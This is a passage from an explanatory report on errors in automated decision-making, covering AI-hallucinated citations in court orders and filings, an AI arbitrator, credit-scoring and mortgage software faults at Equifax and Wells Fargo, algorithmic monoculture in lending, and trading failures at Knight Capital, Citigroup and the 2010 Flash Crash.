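The choice-of-law experiment scored only the outcome. A real ruling also has to name the parties, quote statutes and cite earlier cases, and an LLM can invent any of these in a form that looks genuine, an error known as hallucination.

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. A group of teachers, students and parents sued. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge, issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency block on the law. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. It quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear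 in the court record. It also stated, without evidence, that three colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the day after that, without explanation. When they asked him to restore the original to the public record, he refused and called the mistakes "clerical". In an October letter for a Senate committee, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. The court had then published an early draft without the usual review, which includes several readings and citation-checking software.

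The skipped review explains the errors in the first order but not those in the second. The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of the City of Norfolk*, a 1974 appeals court decision that does not exist. Mississippi Today, a news site, questioned the citation within a week. *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, noted this at the time. In August Wingate nevertheless made the corrected order part of a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court gives its final ruling. His October letter did not mention *Cousins*. The order citing the false case therefore stayed in force for more than a year after Mississippi Today questioned it.

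On 22 October 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different trial judge. It did not impose a sanction or decide whether the law is constitutional. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which Judge Jerry Smith called the earlier proceedings "a botch job".

It is hard to say how much of this outcome to blame on AI. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, told the appeals court that the errors were serious but that AI had not told Wingate to grant the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). Wingate maintained that the core legal reasoning was sound. The appeals court disagreed and found that he had misread Supreme Court precedent, which might have been enough to overturn the injunction even without the invented material. The change of judge is easier to trace to the AI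 errors. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, quotes the finding that "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings".

The plaintiffs had no part in the mistake but lost the most when they lost the protection they had won. Their lawyer told the Associated Press that the law could take effect once the time for asking the court to reconsider had passed (Los Angeles Times, *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban*, 2026). The plaintiffs can't claim damages from Wingate, because judges are immune from such suits.

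Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of all the cited cases attached. This should catch invented cases, since they can't be printed, but it would not reveal relevant cases that the draft leaves out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls these errors of omission and points out that they can be found only by redoing the research.

### Other orders with invented cases

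In an unrelated case, a second federal judge admitted that staff had used AI to prepare a faulty order. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports that this judge, too, said the order had not gone through the usual review.

According to Dechert, an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator from the state's bureau of investigation that he had used OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. The judge had done the research himself, and the order was not an early draft released by mistake.

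An invented case can also enter a ruling through one of the parties. American judges often ask a lawyer to submit a proposed order, which the judge may edit and sign. In a Georgia murder case, the trial court's order refusing a new trial cited at least five non-existent cases, and at least five more citations did not support the point they were attached to. These figures come from a hearing at the state's supreme court, reported in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026). The prosecutor said the court had revised her proposed order, but the chief justice replied that the false cases were already in her first brief. The error helped keep the conviction in place and came to light only because the defendant appealed.

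The few known cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, because most rulings are never appealed and the winning side's lawyers have little reason to check the citations in an order. Williams reports that more than 60% of 112 federal judges who answered a recent survey use at least one AI tool, and 30% use AI for legal research.

### Why the count of false filings gives no error rate

Far more is known about lawyers' filings, thanks to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who has collected court documents containing AI hallucinations since April 2023. His database held 1,600 examples from 35 countries in mid-2026, 1,116 of them from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Williams gives a later count of over 2,293.

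Calculating an error rate from this count would require the total number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows. If lawyers and litigants had filed 1 million, 2,293 bad ones would be about 2.3 in 1,000. If they had filed 10 million, the rate would be about 0.23 in 1,000. The rate could therefore be well above or well below the guide figure for near-perfect systems.

The count of 2,293 is also incomplete because the database is crowd-sourced and includes only hallucinations that somebody noticed and reported. False citations are easy to confirm, but a real case that the filing misdescribes takes longer to spot, and an omitted case may never be noticed. Hallucinations in filings rose eightfold in a year in Charlotin's data, but that could reflect wider use of AI, more careful checking by courts, or both.

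The numbers also don't measure how much harm followed. Charlotin notes that some lawyers win despite the false citations because they were right on the merits. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over seven false or distorted quotations but granted part of his motion. After a law clerk caught other false quotations in the first draft, the lawyer had asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

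Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that courts need to know how often each tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Studies have measured only how often tools fail. In those he cites, general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law questions wrongly, and commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions. Newer systems have replaced the ones tested, so these figures are a poor guide to current tools. New York's rules nonetheless require lawyers to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and people without a lawyer have the same duty where a judge has adopted the state's model rule.

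### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, parties agree to let a neutral person settle their dispute privately instead of going to court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division, together known as AAA-ICDR, opened an AI arbitrator to the public. It handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, and both parties must choose it. If either declines, the case goes to a human arbitrator. *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, adds that the cases must be of low value, with no live witnesses and no complex questions of fact or law.

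A case passes through the system as follows:

1. The parties upload their claims and documents, and the system summarises them.
2. Each party reviews the summary and can correct it. AAA-ICDR (2025) describes this as the first level of human oversight.
3. The system assesses the evidence, applies the law, recommends an outcome and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator with training in supervising the system reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award, which is binding.

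The second step is a better check than any in Wingate's chambers. Each party knows its own case and has money at stake, so it is likely to notice an invented fact or a missing document. But the parties check only whether the system has interpreted their submissions correctly. The reasoning and the result are checked by the human arbitrator alone, who starts from a finished draft. A mistake at this stage is hard to undo, because courts seldom reopen an award merely because the arbitrator misread the facts or the law. Akin Gump also notes that AAA-ICDR's rules exclude the arbitrator's liability.

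AAA-ICDR trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. This teaches it to decide as past arbitrators did, including where they were wrong.

The published results concern time and cost. In trials, cases reportedly finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. AAA-ICDR also projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40–50%, about twice what the trials found. In February 2026 Akin Gump was still waiting for reliable data on the quality of the awards. Outsiders cannot judge the system's accuracy without knowing how often the human arbitrator changes the outcome or how often a second arbitrator would have decided differently.

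The restrictions limit the harm from any one error. The loser of a small construction claim loses only money, and both sides accepted the risk. AAA-ICDR plans to extend the system to other industries and higher-value claims, which would weaken this protection.

### Machine-made decisions and the English courts

Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the senior civil judge in England and Wales, predicted in an August 2026 lecture in Sydney that the public would come to trust machine decisions once they proved as reliable as human ones. He expected people to prefer a result within minutes, at little or no cost, to a wait of months or years. Assessing personal injury damages could be an early use, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*.

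Vos pointed out that eBay already settles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 among those 54 million automated decisions would mean 54,000 wrong results a year. Most would involve small purchases, and the buyer could usually absorb the loss.

Two months later the English judiciary published a position statement from Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI and Vos's successor. Under the statement, as quoted by Legal Cheek, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case", and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A central steering group oversees all development, trials and use of the tools, and handles concerns about them.

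The two positions are closer than they look. Vos also opposes fully automated judgments unless the parties have given free and informed consent, and believes that replacing judges would need legislation. The two sides differ mostly in how well they expect a judge's approval to work as a safeguard. Vos warned that a judge who receives 1,000 machine-made decisions will end up approving them under pressure of time and money. The machine would then decide the cases, even though the judge had formally complied with the rule. Reading 1,000 decisions at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, and ten minutes is barely enough to start on the evidence.

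Birss avoided this problem when he had ChatGPT write part of a judgment in 2023. He explained that he already knew the answer and could tell whether the text was acceptable. The Oklahoma judge asked ChatGPT for cases he did not know, so he had to look up each one to find out whether it was real. A judge with 1,000 unfamiliar files is in the same position, except that each answer is a complete decision, and checking it means hearing the case again.

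## Automated lending and credit scoring

Lenders refuse many routine applications without anyone reviewing them. A refusal usually depends on several programs run by different companies, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the later ones.

### From credit file to servicing

Suppose a woman in the United States applies for a $300,000 mortgage. The lender buys her credit file from one or more of the three big credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). The file lists her loans, cards and missed payments. Banks and debt collectors, which the industry calls furnishers, supply the entries. They sometimes report a debt she has already paid or one that belongs to someone else.

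A consumer can dispute a wrong entry in a credit report, but software handles most of that process. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, examined how Equifax handles disputes, of which it receives about 765,000 a month. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax sent most disputes about debts to the furnisher, the company that had reported the debt, with one or two numeric codes to describe the problem. The furnisher replied with a two-digit code. Equifax accepted the vast majority of replies without review, even where the consumer's documents contradicted them, so the furnisher in effect decided disputes about its own reporting.

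A deleted entry could also come back if the furnisher sold the debt to another collector, because the new collector's report might not match the deleted record closely enough for Equifax's software to block it. After two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax presumed that any further dispute was frivolous unless it contained new information. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting the findings.

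Monthly complaints to the CFPB about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to *Credit Reporting* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Goodwin. Errors may not have risen as fast, because one error can lead to several complaints. The CFPB has also cut back its enforcement. SAN's *Gutted Consumer Financial Protection Bureau leaves some without credit help* describes an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that far fewer complaints against TransUnion and Experian now end in relief. There was no similar decline at Equifax, which is still under a CFPB order. This suggests that getting an error corrected depends partly on whether a regulator is monitoring the company.

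Next, a program derives facts called attributes from the credit file, such as the number of months since the last late payment, and a formula turns them into a score, commonly between 300 and 850. A wrong attribute gives a wrong score even if the file and the formula are both correct.

The lender compares the score with a cut-off, say 660, and usually also considers income and the value of the house. Some lenders let a loan officer override the result. The EU's highest court, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, treated the score itself as an automated decision when lenders rely on it heavily.

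If the lender approves the loan, the score also affects the interest rate. On this woman's mortgage, a rate of 6.75% instead of 6.5% costs about $50 more a month, or nearly $18,000 over 30 years. She would probably never suspect an error, because the lender approved her loan.

Once a borrower has the loan, servicing software applies her payments and calculates fees. If she falls behind, it may also work out whether she qualifies for easier terms. A mistake here can lead to her losing the house. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank Wells Fargo describes about 190 borrowers whom the bank wrongly recorded as dead and therefore never considered for easier terms.

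### Three weeks of wrong scores at Equifax

On 17 March 2022, Equifax deployed test code on a live server that calculated credit scores. For some attributes, the program then measured time up to a fixed date instead of the current date.

For example, suppose a formula takes off 30 points for a late payment in the past 24 months, and a man last paid late on 1 February 2020. On 1 April 2022, 26 months later, he should lose nothing. If the program counts only to 1 December 2021, it gets 22 months and takes off the 30 points. The fault could also raise a score by leaving out a late payment made after the fixed date. People whose attributes did not depend on the date kept the right score.

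The CFPB dates the end of the fault to 8 April, while Equifax (2022) stated that it fixed it on 6 April. A letter from Senator Warren's office cited early reports suggesting that about 12% of scores might be wrong. Equifax reported that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more. The CFPB found that 139,000 people lost 25 points or more and that over 600,000 lost at least 10. The 25-point figures probably differ because Equifax counted rises as well as falls.

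Equifax correctly pointed out that a shift in a score does not necessarily change a lender's decision. A loss of 10 points matters most to people just above a cut-off. If the 600,000 people were spread evenly over the scale from 300 to 850, which contains 55 bands of 10 points, about 11,000 of them would have dropped below any given cut-off. Lenders also use cut-offs to set interest rates, so the fault could have cost people money at several points on the scale. The CFPB estimated that thousands of consumers may have received worse terms.

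The people affected had little chance of noticing, because the entries in their credit files were still correct and anyone who checked their own report would have found nothing to dispute. Equifax also sold incorrect attributes to customers who used them in other scoring formulas, so a lender could be misled without buying a score from Equifax.

The CFPB concluded that Equifax had broken its legal duty to follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy". In August 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement for about 4 million people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors*. Equifax denies wrongdoing, and the final hearing is due on 22 January 2027. Manins (2026) reports in *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* that lawyers call it the largest class settlement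 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It comes to about $25 a person before legal fees.

### Eight years of wrong refusals at Wells Fargo

In 2009, the US Treasury set up a programme to help people who had fallen behind on their mortgages. It paid the banks that serviced the loans $1,000 for each permanent modification to easier terms. The government offered a free tool for deciding who qualified, but Wells Fargo used its own software, according to a lawsuit that HousingWire describes.

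The calculation included the bank's legal fees for the foreclosure, which the programme capped. According to the borrowers who sued, the software added the cap to the actual fees when it should have used the cap as a limit. With fees of $1,200 and a cap of $2,000, it would have counted $3,200. The inflated costs made some qualified borrowers appear ineligible.

Wells Fargo disclosed the error in 2018 and first estimated that it had wrongly refused about 625 customers and foreclosed on 400 of them. By November it had raised the figures to 870 refusals and about 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018). These figures, which people usually quote, are too low.

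A class action against Wells Fargo on behalf of people who had lost their homes at first covered 510 borrowers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020). Shortly after the court approved that settlement, the bank found 741 more, according to *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), bringing the known foreclosures to about 1,250. By December 2022, the CFPB had counted about 3,200 accounts with wrong outcomes of some kind, for which the bank was paying $77.2 million.

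The bank had learned of the fault in late 2013 but concluded that it did not affect anyone's chance of a loan modification. It tried to correct the calculation anyway, and found in March 2018 that the correction had not worked.

A separate error at the same bank shows how easily a review can miss this kind of harm. Between 2013 and 2014, a software fault miscalculated escrow, the money a borrower sets aside for taxes and insurance, in 76,720 accounts. It led to about 184 wrong refusals, or 1 in 417 of those accounts. The rate was presumably this low because most borrowers were not close enough to a limit for the mistake to matter. A random check of 300 of those accounts would have had a 49% chance of finding no wrong refusals.

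Alicia Hernandez, who started the class action, fell behind on her loan in 2012 or 2013. Wells Fargo refused her a modification and foreclosed on her New Jersey condominium in 2015. Three years later it sent her a letter explaining the miscalculation, with a cheque for about $15,000. The plaintiffs put the damage to the first 510 borrowers at $65 million, or about $127,000 each, and the bank paid them about half of that. Some would probably have lost their homes even with a modification, but nobody can now tell which ones.

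| | Equifax | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About three weeks | About eight years |
| People affected | About 4 million in the settlement | About 3,200 accounts |
| Usual harm | None, or a refusal or a higher rate | Refusal of easier terms, often followed by loss of the home |
| Compensation | $100 million proposed, about $25 each | $77.2 million, about $24,000 each |

Settlements are a rough measure of harm, but the two totals are similar, while the amounts per person differ almost a thousandfold. An expected-loss calculation would therefore rate the faults about equally serious, even though they need different checks. Equifax could have found its fault by comparing the scores from 16 and 18 March, because so many changed at once. The Wells Fargo errors averaged about one a day nationwide, too few to stand out in any daily total, so finding them required redoing the calculation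 for refused borrowers.

### Ten lenders and one model

An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can apply to another. This helps less if the second lender is likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose 1,000,000 good applicants each apply to the same ten lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 1% of them. The table compares ten independent models with one model shared by all ten lenders.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
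|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People refused at least once | About 95,600 | 10,000 |
| People refused by all ten | Practically none | 10,000 |

If ten lenders use independent models that each wrongly refuse 1% of good applicants, the chance that all ten refuse the same good applicant is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 100 billion billion. Few people apply to ten lenders, but with three, the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 if the models are independent and 1 in 100 if they are the same. No lender could tell from its own records which is the case, because its error rate is 1% either way.

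Real lenders' errors are partly shared and partly independent. Suppose ten lenders use different models, and each wrongly rejects 1% of good applicants. If 1 good applicant in 1,000 has an unusual history that all ten models misjudge, and the lenders' other errors are independent, then shared errors make up only a tenth of each lender's mistakes. Yet out of a million good applicants, 1,000 can't borrow from any of the ten. Using different models also doesn't protect an applicant whose credit file contains an error if every lender reads the same file.

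Choosing the shared model may still be in each lender's own interest. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) analyses two firms that take turns hiring from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with a common algorithm or with its own, less accurate evaluator. Under some conditions both firms choose the algorithm, although they would hire better people overall with their own evaluators. This happens because the firm that picks second, using the same ranking, learns nothing new about the remaining candidates, while an independent ranking might place a good candidate higher than the algorithm did.

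The same logic applies to two lenders choosing between a shared score that wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants and their own staff, who wrongly refuse 12%. Each lender makes fewer errors with the score. But if both use it, 10% of good applicants are refused by both lenders, compared with 1.44% (12% of 12%) if both rely on their staff and the staff err independently. The hiring model does not apply exactly, because a firm fills a limited number of jobs while a lender can grant many loans.

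Kleinberg and Raghavan studied the cost to the firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people whom every decision-maker fails. They measure the effect by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share to expect if failures were independent:

H = P(all decision-makers fail the person) ÷ (product of their separate failure rates)

An H of 1 means no more repeated failure than chance would produce. If two lenders each fail 1% of applicants, we would expect both to fail the same applicant in 1 in 10,000 cases by chance. If they share a model, both fail the same 1 in 100 applicants, and H is 100.

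Researchers tested whether models trained on the same data are more likely to misclassify the same people. One of their datasets held 1,000 German credit records. They trained one model to predict whether the borrower was a good risk and another to predict whether the loan was above a certain size. In some runs both models learned from the same records, and in others they learned from different records drawn from the same source. Models that shared records generally misclassified the same people more often, although their error rates were nearly identical to those of the other models. The pattern was not perfectly consistent, partly because few people were misclassified by every model and small changes in training altered that number.

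In a larger set of US census records, H was clearly higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that compares only group averages could therefore miss people whom every model misjudges. In all these tests, each model predicted something different about a person, so the experiments support the general mechanism but don't measure how often competing lenders refuse the same applicant.

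*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It calculates how much total value a hiring market can lose when firms act selfishly on shared advice, and finds that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in such a market. The paper leaves other models of monoculture to future work. Total welfare can stay high while the same few people lose every time. In the ten-lender example, 99% of good applicants get every loan they ask for when the lenders share a model, compared with 90.4% when the models are independent.

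### When good years mislead a model

Errors that let bad loans through can also happen together. A lender usually fits its model to loans from recent years. If those were good years, borrowers with no savings mostly kept their jobs and repaid, so the model learns that savings hardly matter. In a recession, many of these borrowers lose their incomes at the same time. The model may still rank borrowers correctly, but every group defaults more often than it predicted. Selective labels make this worse, because the lender only sees whether people repay if it granted them a loan.

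Suppose a bank has 10,000 mortgages and its model puts the chance of default at 2% a year. If borrowers defaulted independently, the bank could expect about 200 defaults, and almost always between 170 and 230. The Basel rules instead assume that borrowers' fortunes partly move together. Their formula for the default rate in a year so bad that only 1 in 1,000 is worse is

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + 3.09√ρ) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]

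Here p is the average chance of default, and ρ measures how closely borrowers' fortunes are linked. The rules set ρ at 0.15 for home loans. Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, Φ⁻¹ does the reverse, and 3.09 is the position that corresponds to 1 in 1,000. With p at 2%, the formula gives a default rate of 17.6%. If each mortgage is for $200,000 and the bank loses a quarter of that on default, the bank needs to be able to absorb about $88 million.

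But suppose the bank fitted its model to data from good years and the true long-run average is 4%. The formula then gives 27.4%, and the loss is about $137 million. The bank allowed for a severe recession but started from the wrong average, so it is $49 million short. Model-risk rules for banks try to catch such mistakes in advance, but a few good years of records contain little evidence of what a recession would do.

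If many lenders rely on one score, they will have lent too much to the same kinds of borrower. When those borrowers default, the lenders sell houses at the same time, prices fall, and each lender recovers less per loan. Many of the Wells Fargo borrowers owed more than their homes were worth by the time the bank foreclosed. A recession also puts more people through the software that handles late payments. The Wells Fargo fault began during the recovery from a housing crisis, when many borrowers needed a loan modification.

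### Language models in underwriting

Conventional software caused the Equifax and Wells Fargo errors. LLMs can do parts of underwriting (the assessment of a loan application) that a scoring formula can't, such as reading payslips and bank statements, interpreting an applicant's letter about a missed payment, or drafting the summary that a loan officer uses to decide. There is little public evidence of how often LLMs make mistakes on real applications, so most of what is known comes from experiments on other tasks.

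Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that several lenders could misread an applicant's unusual documents in the same way. Rizner's contract experiment showed that changing the instructions can move a model's recommendations by more than 20 percentage points, so a lender that rewords a prompt might loosen or tighten its credit policy without meaning to. Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its answer. This is a practical problem for US lenders, which must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. A lender that uses a points formula can find those reasons in the calculation.

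A lender can reduce these risks by using the LLM only to extract figures and leaving the decision to a conventional model, but extraction errors can still lead to wrong decisions. If a payslip shows $2,000 for two weeks and the LLM records it as a month's pay, the applicant's monthly income falls from about $4,333 to $2,000, and the scoring model refuses the loan because it was given the wrong income, even though it works as designed. Comparing the extracted figure with the income that the applicant stated would catch this error, unless the LLM had filled in both numbers from the same payslip.

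## Automated trading

Wells Fargo's wrong refusals went unnoticed for years, but a trading error usually shows up within minutes. By then the firm may own billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody meant to buy.

### From instruction to order

A trade starts with a signal or a client's instruction. A signal is the result of a calculation, such as a prediction that a share price will rise in the next minute, and the firm often trades on it with its own money. A client might instruct the firm to buy 200,000 shares for a pension fund. In both cases the system creates a parent order, which records what to trade and how much.

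An execution algorithm splits a large order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders and sets the time, price and quantity of each. The CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, notes that these programs often run without human intervention and that large investors use them to get a good average price. One common method, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), spreads an order over the day in line with how much others are trading. Another program, the router, sends the child orders to the exchanges. As the exchanges report completed trades, the system subtracts them from the parent order and stops when nothing remains.

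If a fault makes the system trade too much, the loss is roughly

loss = unwanted trading per minute × minutes until it stops × cost of reversing each dollar of it

Reversing mistaken trades costs money because large trades move prices. A firm that buys too many shares pushes the price up as it buys and down as it sells the surplus. If it buys $100 million of unwanted shares a minute for ten minutes and loses 3% in selling them, the error costs $30 million. How long the trading lasts depends on how quickly staff realise their own system is responsible and find a way to stop it.

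### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened next in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Power Peg used a counter to detect when it had filled a parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, but this did no harm while Power Peg was unused. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that determines which function the router runs. A technician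 failed to copy the new code to one of SMARS's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The flag now switched on the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the server bought them 100 at a time, it should have stopped after ten purchases. Instead it kept buying, and every extra share belonged to Knight. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

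Starting at about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Over the next 45 minutes of trading, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them, and would have to buy them back. Knight built up these positions at an average of about $148 million a minute and lost over $460 million on them, about 7% of their combined value. Many accounts give the loss as $440 million.

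The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm's main monitoring tool did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they could not quickly trace the growth because the account also held positions from other sources. They also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

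While technology staff looked for the cause, the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers had been working correctly, but without the new code they began running Power Peg too.

In 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the share price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors paid too much and others too little.

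Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller mistake of the same kind ten months earlier, when a trading desk used test data to quote real prices after a weekend exercise. The firm tightened the controls on that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Its compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

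### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London business entered a far larger order by mistake, but the firm lost about a tenth as much. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, investigated and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

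The trader then checked the field that normally shows the basket's value, which is the number of units multiplied by the previous day's closing price. The price feed was down, and the program had substituted −1 for the missing price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed a trader to override. A final box put the total at about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. This is what happened to the $444 billion:

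| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| Blocked when the trader entered the order | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic checks after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled the order | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order, but Citigroup still sold 24 times what the trader had intended. The blocks that traders could not override had a limit of $2 billion for each share, and most of the 349 orders were smaller than that. A limit on the whole basket would have cancelled everything. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but London had only a warning. Because of the missing price, that warning showed only that the total could not be found.

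The execution algorithm worked as designed and also limited the damage. It was a VWAP program that spread the sales over the rest of the day, so only a small part of the order had reached the market when the trader cancelled it 14 minutes later. It sold about $100 million a minute, two-thirds of Knight's rate, for less than a third of the time. Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of what it had sold, which was less than the two fines totaling £61.6 million.

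The monitoring teams did not catch the mistake. The team that usually watched these trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, the covering team phoned trading desks and checked newswires to find out what was moving the market. A second monitoring team, whose system had filtered out nearly all the alerts, sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. The trader had noticed the error on a different screen, which showed a large and growing negative position where there should have been a positive one.

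Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the sales coincided with the fall, which is sensible because it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from Citigroup's sales and how much from other traders reacting to them.

Citigroup also had an earlier warning. In May 2018, the firm was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not notice until after the market closed that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. It then added a check for the exchanges' size limits, which fixed that problem but would not have prevented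 the 2022 error. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the firm tested its systems one at a time and did not follow an order through all of them.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

At Knight and Citigroup, investigators could compare what the system did with what the firm wanted and identify the step that went wrong. In the Flash Crash, share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour, and the official explanation does not depend on any program having malfunctioned.

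Investors were already nervous that afternoon because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the joint CFTC and SEC report, quoted in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2010), the company's algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier large sale by the same company took more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

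A rule based on volume is reasonable as long as heavy trading means there are many buyers. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next, and the market can probably absorb them. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If this raises volume to 40,000, the algorithm sells 3,600, even though there are no new buyers.

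High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first to buy the contracts. They then tried to resell them, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy E-minis had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. The price dropped 5.1% in 13 minutes.

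At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that a short pause helps because it stops traders from demanding to trade immediately and lets them return at the same time, so buyers and sellers can meet again. They recommend using such pauses more often.

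The pause applied only to E-minis. Some individual shares kept falling, partly because of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. These prices ranged from a penny or less to as much as $100,000. The main indices ended the day down only about 3%.

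### Disputes about the cause

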